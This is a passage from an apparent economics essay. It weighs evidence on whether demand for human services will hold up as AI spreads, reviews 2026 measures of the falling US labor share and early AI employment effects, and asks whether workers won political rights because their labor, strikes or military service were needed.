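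The finding is weaker evidence that people would still pay for human work than it seems. Comin and colleagues divide the economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services, and services include phone contracts as well as nursing. For most of the period, nobody could buy a lesson or a diagnosis without paying a person to provide it, so we cannot tell from the data whether richer households wanted a human teacher or only the lesson.

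In *What will be scarce?*, Imas reports that the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in 2022, and that the gap was much wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found that, across all consumer spending, richer households devote a larger share to labor-intensive goods and services. That alone would have raised labor's share of income as the country grew richer, but labor's share fell because new technology reduced the labor used to make the goods.

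In *Latent changes in the labour share*, Goos and van't Klooster (2026) find that large shifts in American demand between sectors have so far canceled each other out. They conclude that AI need not make the labor share fall forever, but they do not claim that demand will hold it up.

### Do buyers pay more for a human?

Imas calls work "relational" when a person's involvement is part of what the customer values. The category includes teaching, nursing, therapy, child care, hospitality and the arts, which Imas says employ nearly 50 million Americans. Machines might do most of the tasks in a relational job. A doctor could leave the insurance forms and perhaps the diagnosis to AI, and patients might still pay extra to hear the news from a person.

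Imas traces part of this extra value to the wish to have what others cannot. In experiments with Kristof Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that randomly chosen others would be unable to buy it. The buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off.

Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether this works for things that AI makes. They had participants bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-made print by 21%. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said that participants paid real money, that each saw only one version of the offer, and that the alternative to a single copy was a run of 500. Imas also said that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI print, which does not fit the 21% increase. The essay does not give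 the number of bidders, so it is hard to tell how precise either percentage is.

Even if the numbers hold up, much of the extra value of a human-made print came from its uniqueness and was lost when there were 500 copies. This is encouraging for a portrait painter or private tutor, who serves one customer at a time, but much less so for a novelist or recording artist.

In most other experiments, people liked a work less if they thought a machine had made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies that found this for paintings, music and news headlines, even though the work was identical. In a survey in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person.

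How people spend their money is less clear. Bowdoin's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Abel and Johnson paid over 650 people $3.50 each to read and assess a story that ChatGPT had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. They told only half of the readers that AI had written it. Those readers spent as much time and money on the story as the others, according to the researchers' summary in Stuff (2025). *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) reports that sales on a large online marketplace for images rose after AI-made pictures arrived, but human creators lost ground.

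The premium also depends on buyers knowing who made the thing. ProMarket (2026) reports that listeners enjoyed AI-generated music, and some preferred it, until they learned where it came from. In experiments that Columbia Business School describes, labeling a picture as human-made raised its value only when people saw it next to pictures labeled as AI-made. Musicians would need trustworthy proof that a person made their recordings if buyers could not tell them from a machine's, but a nurse at the bedside would not need such proof, at least until robots could pass for people.

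All these studies are about art, music and stories, which are cheap to copy. Imas's argument depends more on care and teaching, and the experiments offer little direct evidence about those.

### Four forces against human services

Trammell thinks the models that predict a labor share near zero are probably right in the long run. He gives four main reasons, and the most important is that machines will keep making new kinds of things.

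In the example above, labor's share reached 99% because all ten units of machine-made goods were of the same kind. If they were instead one unit each of ten different products, each as satisfying as the first, people would spend only 1% of their money on human services. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% now because other firms kept inventing drinks, even though the company controls its supply and many people are loyal to it.

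Trammell also imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 reasoning that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend all their extra income on singers. A thousand years later, people are much richer but spend almost nothing on singers, because they can now buy cars and smartphones. In the United States today, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of GDP.

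Imas objects that performers are the wrong test, because relational work also includes schools and hospitals, which take a much larger share of our income than they once did. Their share did grow, but at a time when machines could not teach or nurse, so the growth doesn't show whether people would still pay for human teachers and nurses if machines could do those jobs.

The second force is the customer's limited time. Human services usually take up some of it, and if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, an evening at a concert would mean giving up something better. Trammell expects that people who prefer driverless taxis would turn down a ride with a human driver even if it were free. Appetite and space at home are also limited, so a dinner cooked by a person replaces one that a machine may cook better. This force could reduce wages as well as labor's share, because customers might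 not want the service at any price. It also limits how much work a small group of very rich owners could provide for everyone else, since someone with a million times the average income cannot attend a million times as many concerts. The argument is weaker for services that save the customer time, such as child care, which parents may want a person to provide while they are elsewhere.

Human work would also compete with other scarce things for people's money. The supply of natural beaches and historical artifacts is limited, and owners of land and minerals might collect much of what people no longer need to spend on manufactured goods. Mining already accounts for 1.2% of American GDP, more than the arts and entertainment sector. People also sometimes spend to beat a rival, as in lawsuits, advertising and war, so having plenty does not make them stop.

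Finally, owners may invest their income instead of spending it on consumption. Once machines can build machines, money invested in more machines need never reach a worker. If owners invested 90% of all income and households divided the remaining 10% as Albrecht assumes, labor's share would fall from 4.5% to 0.45%. Trammell thinks that some rich people would compete over the size of their fortunes and that research into new products could absorb a growing part of income.

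Albrecht takes these arguments seriously but replies that machine-made variety would have to draw spending away from every labor-intensive service at once. That would have to happen for demand for labor to reach zero, but labor's share could approach zero, as Trammell predicts, without it. Coke lost most of its market share without disappearing. People might likewise keep selling their services, even at good wages, while those services become a tiny part of a huge economy.

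### What would settle the question

Imas wants economists to measure, job by job, how much more customers will pay when a person does a particular task and machines do the rest. For example, patients could choose between hearing a diagnosis from a doctor and hearing the same one from a machine for less. Actual purchases would be better evidence than surveys, given how readers in the ChatGPT story experiment behaved.

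Driverless taxis, AI tutors and AI-generated music are already sold alongside human versions. If customers keep paying extra for a person once the machine version is better, cheaper and no longer a novelty, that would support Imas. If the premium shrinks as the machine versions improve, Trammell is probably right.

The share of spending that goes to people, in fields where machines can do the same work, should be tracked as average incomes rise and new products appear. This is more useful than comparing rich and poor households at one moment, which will not settle whether people would still pay for human work. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell notes that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on handmade goods and performers since the Dark Ages.

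For decades, the share of income spent on computing fell although the number of transistors grew at least a trillionfold, because each additional one was worth so much less. The table shows the same pattern, with machine-made goods losing their value as they become plentiful. But Patel points out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, although better chips have since come out. If rents keep rising while the stock of chips grows, people are finding new uses for AI faster than they are tiring of the old ones, and a smaller share of their spending will be left for human services.

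## Is human labor already losing value?

American workers receive a smaller share of income than at any time on record. Most of the decline came before anyone used chatbots at work, though it has sped up in the past year. Meanwhile, pay has barely kept ahead of prices, and unemployment is still low.

### Three measures of labor's share

Published figures for 2026 differ by several points because statisticians divide different amounts.

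Employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything that people and firms earn from production in the country, about $33 trillion a year. Employees are on track to receive less than half of it over the whole of 2026, which would be the first such year since records began in 1929. The 49.6% figure, like the Tax Foundation's 50.4% for the second quarter, doesn't count the earnings of the self-employed as part of labor's share.

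Workers in the US nonfarm business sector received 52.7% of the value of the sector's output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share was 53.7% in the first quarter and 66.2% in late 1960, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It counts the pay of everyone who works in the sector, including an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working, as FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) explains. The sector leaves out farms, government and most nonprofits.

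Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a November speech that labor's share of national income was a record low 52.8% in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). BLS (2026) had published the same number for the nonfarm business sector, so Barr was almost certainly quoting that series, which leaves out part of national income.

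The economist Dean Baker finds no long-run fall in labor's share of income when he looks only at corporations and subtracts depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages. If a company adds $100 of value, pays $60 in wages and spends $15 replacing old computers, workers get 60% of the total but 71% of the $85 left after depreciation. Computers and software need replacing sooner than buildings, so as firms use more of them, labor's share before depreciation can fall while its share after depreciation holds steady.

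| Measure | What it divides | Recent figure | Earlier figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gross domestic income | Employees' pay by all income from production | 49.6% (Q3 2026) | At least half in every year since 1929 |
| Nonfarm business share | All workers' pay, including the self-employed, by the sector's output | 52.7% (Q3 2026) | 66.2% (late 1960) |
| Net corporate share | Corporate employees' pay by corporate output after depreciation | 67.8% (2023) | 67.7% (1947) |

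Baker's figures stop in 2023, so they miss the latest drop. Baker agrees that typical workers' share has fallen, but thinks most of what they lost went to better-paid employees.

Some of the remaining fall may be due to how income is classified. A doctor who owns a practice can take income as profit instead of salary, often to save tax, and statisticians then count it as capital income even though the doctor does the same work. Jared Bernstein, a former economic adviser to President Biden, cites research in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that attributes about a third of the decline to such changes. If the same proportion applied to the BLS series, seven or eight of the eleven points lost since 2000 would remain. Barr also says that a downward trend persists after such adjustments.

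### When the fall happened

The BLS labor share was around 63% in the late twentieth century and began a sustained decline in the early 2000s, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. Barr dates the start to 2001. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%. So well over half of the drop since 2000 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

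The decline has since sped up. According to FRED data, the share was 1.4% to 1.8% lower than a year earlier in each of the first three quarters of 2026, about twice the average rate of decline since 2000.

The New York Fed's researchers doubt that anything new is happening. Before 2000, labor's share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. They think the years since the pandemic broadly fit this pattern, and that the share might recover if the expansion lasts long enough. But they published in June 2026, and the share has fallen by a point since the first quarter. It also recovered little after the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

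### Rival explanations for the long decline

Barr lists three explanations researchers have proposed: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power. Trade is another common explanation.

A company with few competitors can raise the price of a $10 product to $12 while still paying $6 in wages, which cuts labor's share from 60% to 50% without any new machines. Weak unions can also reduce labor's share by letting employers hold wages down while prices stay the same. Bivens and Zipperer blame employers' power over wages for slow wage growth. GDN Online, reporting the second-quarter figures, attributes the long decline in labor's share to weaker unions and globalization.

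One way to test these accounts is to see where in the economy labor's share fell. Hospitals and schools spend more of their income on workers than factories and farms do, so the national share could fall simply because output moved from hospitals and schools to factories and farms. Researchers at the New York Fed separated these shifts from changes within each of fourteen sectors, counting wages and salaries but not benefits. In 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024, changes within sectors accounted for essentially all of the fall. This is evidence against the idea that labor's share fell merely because the country moved away from labor-intensive sectors. It does not rule out trade as a cause, because a manufacturer that sends its assembly work abroad and keeps its design office would lower labor's share within manufacturing.

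In *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, a Boston Fed brief, Garga and Olivei (2026) compare industries to test two of the explanations for the fall in labor's share of income since 2019. They find that technology played some role, but they find only limited evidence that market power rose on its own. They add that technology may itself have given some firms more market power, so the two explanations may overlap.

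Evidence from other countries also supports technology as the explanation, at least for the earlier decades. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *behind declining labor share of income* (2018), found that labor's share of income had fallen in seven of the eight largest economies. It fell in Scandinavia, where unions are strong, and in China, India and Mexico, which received work from richer countries. Weaker American unions can't explain these declines. The two economists point to the falling price of computers and other equipment, which gave firms everywhere a reason to replace workers with capital.

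But Autor and Kausik found that labor's share rose slightly after 1995 in Japan and the ten European countries they studied, all of which could buy the same cheap computers. So cheap technology alone is probably not enough to lower labor's share, and American policy or the power of large American firms may explain why the United States did worse.

### How much of the recent fall is AI?

Scheid (2026), writing for the data company S&P Global, attributes part of the fall in workers' share of income to firms' adoption of AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, disagrees. In an interview for *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), he argues that the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate AI. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring after pandemic overstaffing, and capital spending.

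The BLS figures mostly support Daco. Output per hour has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous twelve years but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Several such quarters in a row would be harder to explain without AI, but one is weak evidence, and BLS first estimated this one at 3.6%.

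Much of the gain in productivity has gone to profits. In nonfinancial corporations, output per hour rose 5.0% over the year to the third quarter, and profit per unit of output rose 18.7%, while labor cost per unit fell 0.8%. Daco does not think labor's share will stop falling at 50%.

AI could also hurt workers without replacing any of them. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centers is crowding out other investment, especially in housing and manufacturing. A data center employs far fewer people than a factory or distribution center built with the same money, so demand for labor is lower than it would have been. Krugman expects this to slow wage growth, and conceivably to lower real wages, but not to cause mass unemployment.

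Trade figures make the argument more plausible. According to Roytburg, net imports of the large computers used for AI rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026. Money spent on an imported server pays for no American production, whereas building a house employs local carpenters and electricians. But data centers also need builders, and one manager told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without data centers.

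The New York Fed's analysis ends in 2024, too early to test Krugman's claim. If Krugman is right, some of the damage should be temporary and ease once the building boom slows or savings grow enough to finance other projects too.

### Pay and jobs

Labor's share fell over the past year because output per hour grew much faster than hourly pay. In nonfarm businesses, output per hour rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while real hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose 0.7%. Three months earlier, real hourly compensation was 0.1% lower than a year before, after oil pushed up prices in the spring and summer.

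In November, average hourly earnings were $38.10, up 3.0% over twelve months before inflation, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The BLS figures imply that consumer prices rose about 3.5% over the year to the third quarter. If prices were still rising that fast in November, an hour's pay bought slightly less than it had a year earlier.

Hiring has nearly stopped. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and BLS lowered its earlier estimates for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A loss of 6,000 is too small to distinguish from zero in an employer survey, but the average gain over the previous year was only 67,000 a month, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Unemployment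 was nevertheless 4.0%, and 59.3% of adults had jobs. Unemployment can stay low while hiring is weak if firms rarely dismiss anyone and few new people look for work.

National totals could hide losses in particular occupations. The best-known evidence of such losses is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in 2025 by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly records for millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to people of the same age in less exposed work. There was no such decline among older workers in the exposed occupations. Pay hardly changed, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to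 do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies retreated from a hiring boom, so the timing alone does little to prove that AI caused the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared workers within the same firm, which removes anything that affected a whole company. The pattern also held when they left out technology firms. AI is the most natural explanation, though something else could have made employers want fewer beginners in office jobs in particular. Young people in these occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a loss of this size would barely move the national unemployment rate. Employers may also hire fewer beginners well before they let experienced workers go, just as farmers kept the horses they had for years after breeders began producing fewer foals.

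*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also from 2025, found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. The two studies need not conflict, since the average over all workers can stay flat while beginners do worse. The Danish records also end in 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own.

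Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 managers in four countries, who gave similar answers. More than 90% reported no effect of AI on employment, and about as many reported none on productivity, though they expected larger effects over the next three years. But managers may not count a junior job they never advertised as an effect of AI, and the survey appeared in February, before much of the past year's AI progress.

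Barr said in November that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers and had raised demand in some sectors. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he also saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors.

### Which of the four losses has happened?

Of the four losses, only the fall in labor's share of income is clear in the data, and only for the United States. Part of that fall comes from accounting and depreciation, and most of it happened before generative AI.

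The average real wage has not fallen for long, but it is growing much more slowly than output and may have slipped in some months of 2026. These figures fit both Krugman's argument and the opening example, in which labor's share shrinks while the wage rises, so the next few years of pay data will matter more than the share itself.

Total employment has stalled but not collapsed, and hours worked in nonfarm businesses rose 0.2% over the past year. The loss of work that researchers can most plausibly link to AI is among people at the start of their careers. If that loss spreads to experienced workers in the same occupations, it should begin to appear in the overall figures.

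Average wages are far above subsistence. At November's rates, the average private-sector worker earned about $1,310 a week before tax. But in a 2025 Federal Reserve survey that Barr cited, 31% of respondents did not have the cash for a $500 emergency, so many households would be in trouble long before their wages fell to subsistence.

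## Did ordinary people gain political power because their labor was needed?

In a democracy, households that lose income when their labor is no longer needed can vote for government help. In 1830, at most 3 percent of people in England could vote, and Britain did not give the vote to all adults until 1928. If rulers shared power because they needed people to dig coal and fight wars, people could lose that power once machines do this work, but they might keep it if rulers had other reasons for sharing it.

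Ordinary people have put pressure on rulers by revolting, striking and refusing to fight. Striking works only if somebody needs the strikers' labor, and refusing to fight works only if the government needs soldiers, but people without jobs can still revolt.

### Why a frightened elite might share the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich let the poor vote to prevent a revolution, even though poor voters would probably tax them. The rich could have handed out money and kept power instead, but the poor would not have trusted the money to keep coming.

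In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. The poor can organize a revolt only occasionally, but a revolt always succeeds. The rebels take the country's wealth, though the fighting destroys part of it, and the rich lose everything.

Suppose a poor family earns 10 units a year, and taxing the rich could add at most 6. A revolt would give the family 14 a year from then on. In a year when revolt threatens, the rich could pay the full 6, bringing the family to 16, but the payments would stop once the threat passed. If revolt threatens one year in five, the family can expect an average of only 11.2 a year afterward, so it does better to revolt. If everyone has the vote, the poor majority sets the tax every year and the family gets 16 a year permanently, which is better than revolt. Extending the vote works as a promise because, in the model, the rich cannot take it back.

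By the same arithmetic, workers can be so well organized that they don't win the vote. If nine years in ten were dangerous, the rich would have to pay almost all the time. The family could then expect up to 15.4 a year without the vote, so it would take the money and the rich would keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, gave workers social insurance. They got a government answerable to voters only in 1919, after defeat in the First World War had brought the country close to revolution.

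Some politicians supported reform to avoid revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought the first British reform bill to Parliament in 1831, opposed votes for all men and said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Riots in Hyde Park came shortly before the 1867 Act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. But Acemoglu and Robinson concede that the American evidence is more mixed, and governments did not always let people keep the vote. France gave it to all men after the revolution of 1848 and took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850.

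### Threshing machines and the Reform Act of 1832

In 1830, English farm laborers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks by hand. With a horse-powered machine, one worker could do the work of five. Starting that August, laborers smashed machines, burned haystacks and sent farmers threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing."

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compares mentions of threshing machines in newspaper advertisements and farm surveys with records of the Swing riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one. The link was about a third as strong in parishes near industrial towns, where laborers could more easily find other work.

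Caprettini and Voth also looked at the soil, because machines might have been more common in places that were already restless. Early machines were worth using only for wheat, which British farmers tended not to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, although they had not had less unrest in earlier decades. This method gives an estimate of more than six riots per machine, compared with about 0.4 from the simpler comparison. Six is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3 riots, but 0.4 is probably too low, because most machines never appeared in a newspaper.

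The riots then seem to have helped the reformers. In March 1831, Grey's bill passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. That was too narrow to force it through the House of Lords, so Grey asked the king for a new election, which became a referendum on reform. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. The average share of seats won by reformers rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831, and each additional riot nearby was associated with a gain of 0.47 percentage points.

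The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, so by this estimate the riots account for about 4.5 of the 13.7 points, or a third. Aidt and Franck put the share at about half, and their other methods give larger effects. When they matched similar constituencies, those with more than one riot nearby swung to the reformers by about 14 points more than those with one or none. They also used the spread of the riots along the roads from a village in Kent, which meant that places a few days' walk away had more riots for reasons unrelated to local politics. This method gives an effect large enough to explain the whole swing. The riots do not predict the results of the 1826 and 1830 elections, which is good evidence that the riots changed voters' minds.

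Violence had less effect on politicians. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), a later study by the same two economists, finds that peaceful campaigning, mass support for reform and members' own political interests influenced how members of Parliament voted on the bill in March 1831. Violence had some influence in towns but none in the countryside.

The rioters did not gain the vote. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The 1832 Reform Act enfranchised the better-off householders in the towns and larger tenant farmers in the counties. Most farm laborers did not get the vote until 1884. The riots show that fear could make an elite share power, but in this case the elite shared it with the middle class.

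The Swing riots also show that a threat of revolt needs numbers and anger rather than jobs. Laborers rioted most where machines had made their work least valuable. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, too, rebels gain by seizing the country's wealth, and machines that could run without workers would be even more worth seizing. Jobs helped indirectly, because factories and mines brought people together in towns where they could organize. But the model assumes that every revolt succeeds, whereas the riots failed because soldiers obeyed orders.

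### When could a strike win?

Strikers need to be hard to replace, even if they can't overthrow anyone. The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi based his power resources theory, developed notably in *The Democratic Class Struggle* (1983), on the difference in power between workers and owners. A factory owner can exercise power alone by deciding whether to invest, but a single worker has very little power because the employer can hire someone else. Workers therefore gain power by combining in unions and parties, and Korpi expected the most generous welfare states where they combined most successfully. He also thought workers would strike less once they could get what they wanted through government. Sweden had one of the highest strike rates in the world until the Social Democrats took office in 1932, and one of the lowest after the Second World War.

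The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that some workers had much more power than others because of the jobs they held. By the late nineteenth century, industrial cities ran on coal, which moved from a limited number of mines along a few railways to ports and factories. Miners worked underground in small groups, out of their managers' sight. If they stopped work together with railwaymen and dockers, almost everything else stopped. Mitchell thinks this power helped workers win the vote and social insurance. Oil needed fewer workers, who stayed above ground under supervision, and tankers could change route to avoid a strike. He argues that American planners encouraged Western Europe to switch to oil after 1945 partly to weaken the miners.

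This argument explains the miners' bargaining power better than it explains democracy. France first gave men the vote in 1848 and Britain extended it in 1832 and 1867, both before miners could threaten a national stoppage. Oil did not end workers' power either. In late 1978, striking oil workers in Iran cut off most of the country's exports and helped bring down the shah.

Earlier British protests show how much workers' success depended on whether employers needed them. The Luddites broke machines between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire, knitters smashed the frames of employers who paid low rates. Those employers still needed knitters, and some raised their rates for a while. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth, attacked machines that could do their job. They lost, and their trade disappeared. The Luddites gained no political rights. The government sent thousands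 of troops against them, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death.

The Chartists' People's Charter of 1838 called for a vote for every man, a secret ballot and other reforms. They gathered more than a million signatures in 1839 and more than three million in 1842, but Parliament rejected both petitions. In the summer of 1842, hundreds of thousands of workers went on strike against wage cuts, and many of them resolved to stay out until the Charter became law. They were back at work within weeks. Trade was in a deep slump, so many mill owners lost little by closing. The last great Chartist demonstration, in April 1848, also failed. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) cites a near-consensus among historians that a revolution had no chance in Britain that year. Five of the Charter's six demands eventually became law, but the vote for all men came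 only in 1918.

Strikes for the vote sometimes worked. In April 1893, a general strike in Belgium won a vote for every man within about a week, although wealthier and better-educated men got two or three votes each. A second strike, for equal votes, failed in 1902. In Sweden, strikes and demonstrations preceded the reform of 1909, and in November 1918 workers' protests alarmed the Conservatives into accepting full democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson count these protests as threats of revolution, and the two are often impossible to separate, because a government can see a general strike as the start of a revolt.

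Political power also strengthened workers' bargaining position. The British Parliament recognized trade unions and legalized strikes only after the 1867 Reform Act had given the vote to many urban workers.

### Did soldiers earn the vote?

Governments needed men to fight as well as to work. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compiles the size of the armed forces in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army had to live off the land it marched through, so a very large one would have starved. After 1859, when the French first used trains on a large scale in war, great powers at war had about 2 million more people in uniform on average, and the share of the population serving rose by about two percentage points, to more than double its eighteenth-century level.

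The share fell back after 1970, when missiles and other precise weapons let states strike from a distance. Great powers have fought few wars since then, so the evidence for the fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise.

Mass armies may have given ordinary people bargaining power. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that when states replaced mercenaries with conscripts, elites began to provide public services and took less for themselves so that people would accept having to fight. If this bargain extended to the vote, countries that drafted rich and poor alike early should also have let them vote early. The table compares the dates when conscription became universal, according to Onorato and colleagues, with the dates when all or nearly all men could vote.

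| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for all or nearly all men |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1793–94, then 1905 | 1848 |
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1871, for a parliament that could not appoint ministers |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 |

The dates of conscription and voting rights do not match well. Prussia, Japan and Russia drafted men for decades without giving them much say in government, while Frenchmen had the vote long before universal conscription became permanent. A strong state can force people to fight instead of bargaining with them. Napoleon drafted tens of thousands of men a year, and *Drafting the Great Army* reports that many dodged the draft. Onorato and colleagues suggest that armies this large often went with equal rights for those who served, which need not include democracy. In China in the 1940s,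 communist soldiers fought for a movement that was taking land from landlords but never offered competitive elections.

Italy and Britain fit the theory better because their laws tied the vote to military service. Italy's 1912 reform gave the vote at 21 to men who had done military service, while illiterate men who had not served had to wait until they were 30. Britain's 1918 Act let men who had served in the war vote at 19 and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. But most British men could already vote before the war, so military service can explain only the final extension of the vote to the remaining men.

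Military service probably did more than the vote to raise taxes on the rich. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage study twenty countries over two centuries and find that giving more people the vote did little by itself to raise tax rates on the rich. Rates rose sharply in countries that mobilized mass armies for the world wars, and much less in countries that stayed out. For example, the top US income tax rate went from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. They think people accepted the argument that if the poor had to risk their lives, it was only fair that the rich should at least pay. Governments at war also needed money, but they could have raised it by taxing everyone more evenly.

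If Scheve and Stasavage are right, the case for taxing the rich weakened when governments stopped needing mass armies, well before AI.

### Elites with their own reasons

Lizzeri and Persico explain why an elite might share the vote even if nobody threatened it. If only 100 people can vote, a politician with $1,000 to spend on an election could give almost $20 to each of the 51 voters needed to win. With 10,000 voters, the same money would come to about 20 cents for each of the 5,001 needed, and few people would sell their vote for that. Clean water benefits every voter however many there are, so promising it becomes the better way to win. When only the elite could vote, politicians spent their favors on voters who might change sides, and the rest of the elite got little. If public services are valuable enough, most of the elite is better off with more voters.

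British cities badly needed better sanitation. In the 1830s, life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 years, and the cholera epidemic of 1831–32 killed 32,000 people. The disease spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the money went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. But spending on poor relief fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century.

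Lizzeri and Persico argue that if the vote was mainly a promise of money for the poor, spending on the poor should have risen after the vote was extended. Their objection is strong for the decades after 1832, but the poor did not get the vote that year. Taxes and spending on the poor did grow after 1890, by which time many working men could vote. Lizzeri and Persico do not deny that fear played a part, and the two explanations can both be true.

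Rich families want to avoid cholera whether or not their poor neighbors have jobs. But Lizzeri and Persico suggest that industrialists may have supported reform partly because they wanted the state to educate their workforce, and industrialists would have had less reason to support it if machines had done the work.

Politicians also competed for votes. In 1866, the Conservatives helped defeat a Liberal reform bill. The next year Benjamin Disraeli, who led them in the Commons without a majority, passed a more radical one. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that he was seeking votes, because the 1867 Act raised the electorate by 145% in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45% in the counties, and the party lost the 1868 election. They think Disraeli believed reform was coming anyway and wanted to shape it. That seems likely, but it doesn't explain why reform seemed inevitable.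 Peaceful campaigning may have contributed as much as fear of unrest.

Ideas probably mattered too, though they do not explain well when countries became democracies. Educated people across Europe had read the arguments for equal rights by the early nineteenth century, but Germany and Sweden became democracies decades after France.

### Women and people without work

Women's suffrage is the hardest case to explain by the need for labor. By the middle of the nineteenth century, women made up more than half the workers in British cotton mills, and women everywhere did most of the work of running a home and raising children. Yet they could not vote, while men who lived off their investments could. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it had neither heavy industry nor a mass army. Switzerland did not let women vote in national elections until 1971.

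Britain's 1918 Act limited women's vote to those over 30 who met a property test, usually through their husbands. This excluded most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories during the First World War, though some people credit women's war work with winning them the vote. Frenchwomen had also replaced men in factories during the war, but they could not vote until after the liberation of 1944.

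Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage mainly to changing values. Suffragettes in Britain bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but nobody expected a revolution. They also argue that women's votes would not have cost the rich much, because women as a group were not poorer than men. In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), the political scientist Dawn Teele puts more weight on competition between parties. She finds that women won the vote when a large movement faced politicians who thought they could gain from women's votes. Neither explanation depends on how much employers needed women.

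People who depended on poor relief are a second hard case, because lawmakers barred them from voting. Britain removed this restriction in 1918 and Sweden in 1945, and some American states kept similar rules well into the twentieth century. Many lawmakers apparently thought that only people who supported themselves should vote. Relief recipients gained the vote anyway, though they had almost no labor to withhold. Once most adults could vote, it was hard to justify excluding the rest. Retired people have also kept their votes and considerable influence.

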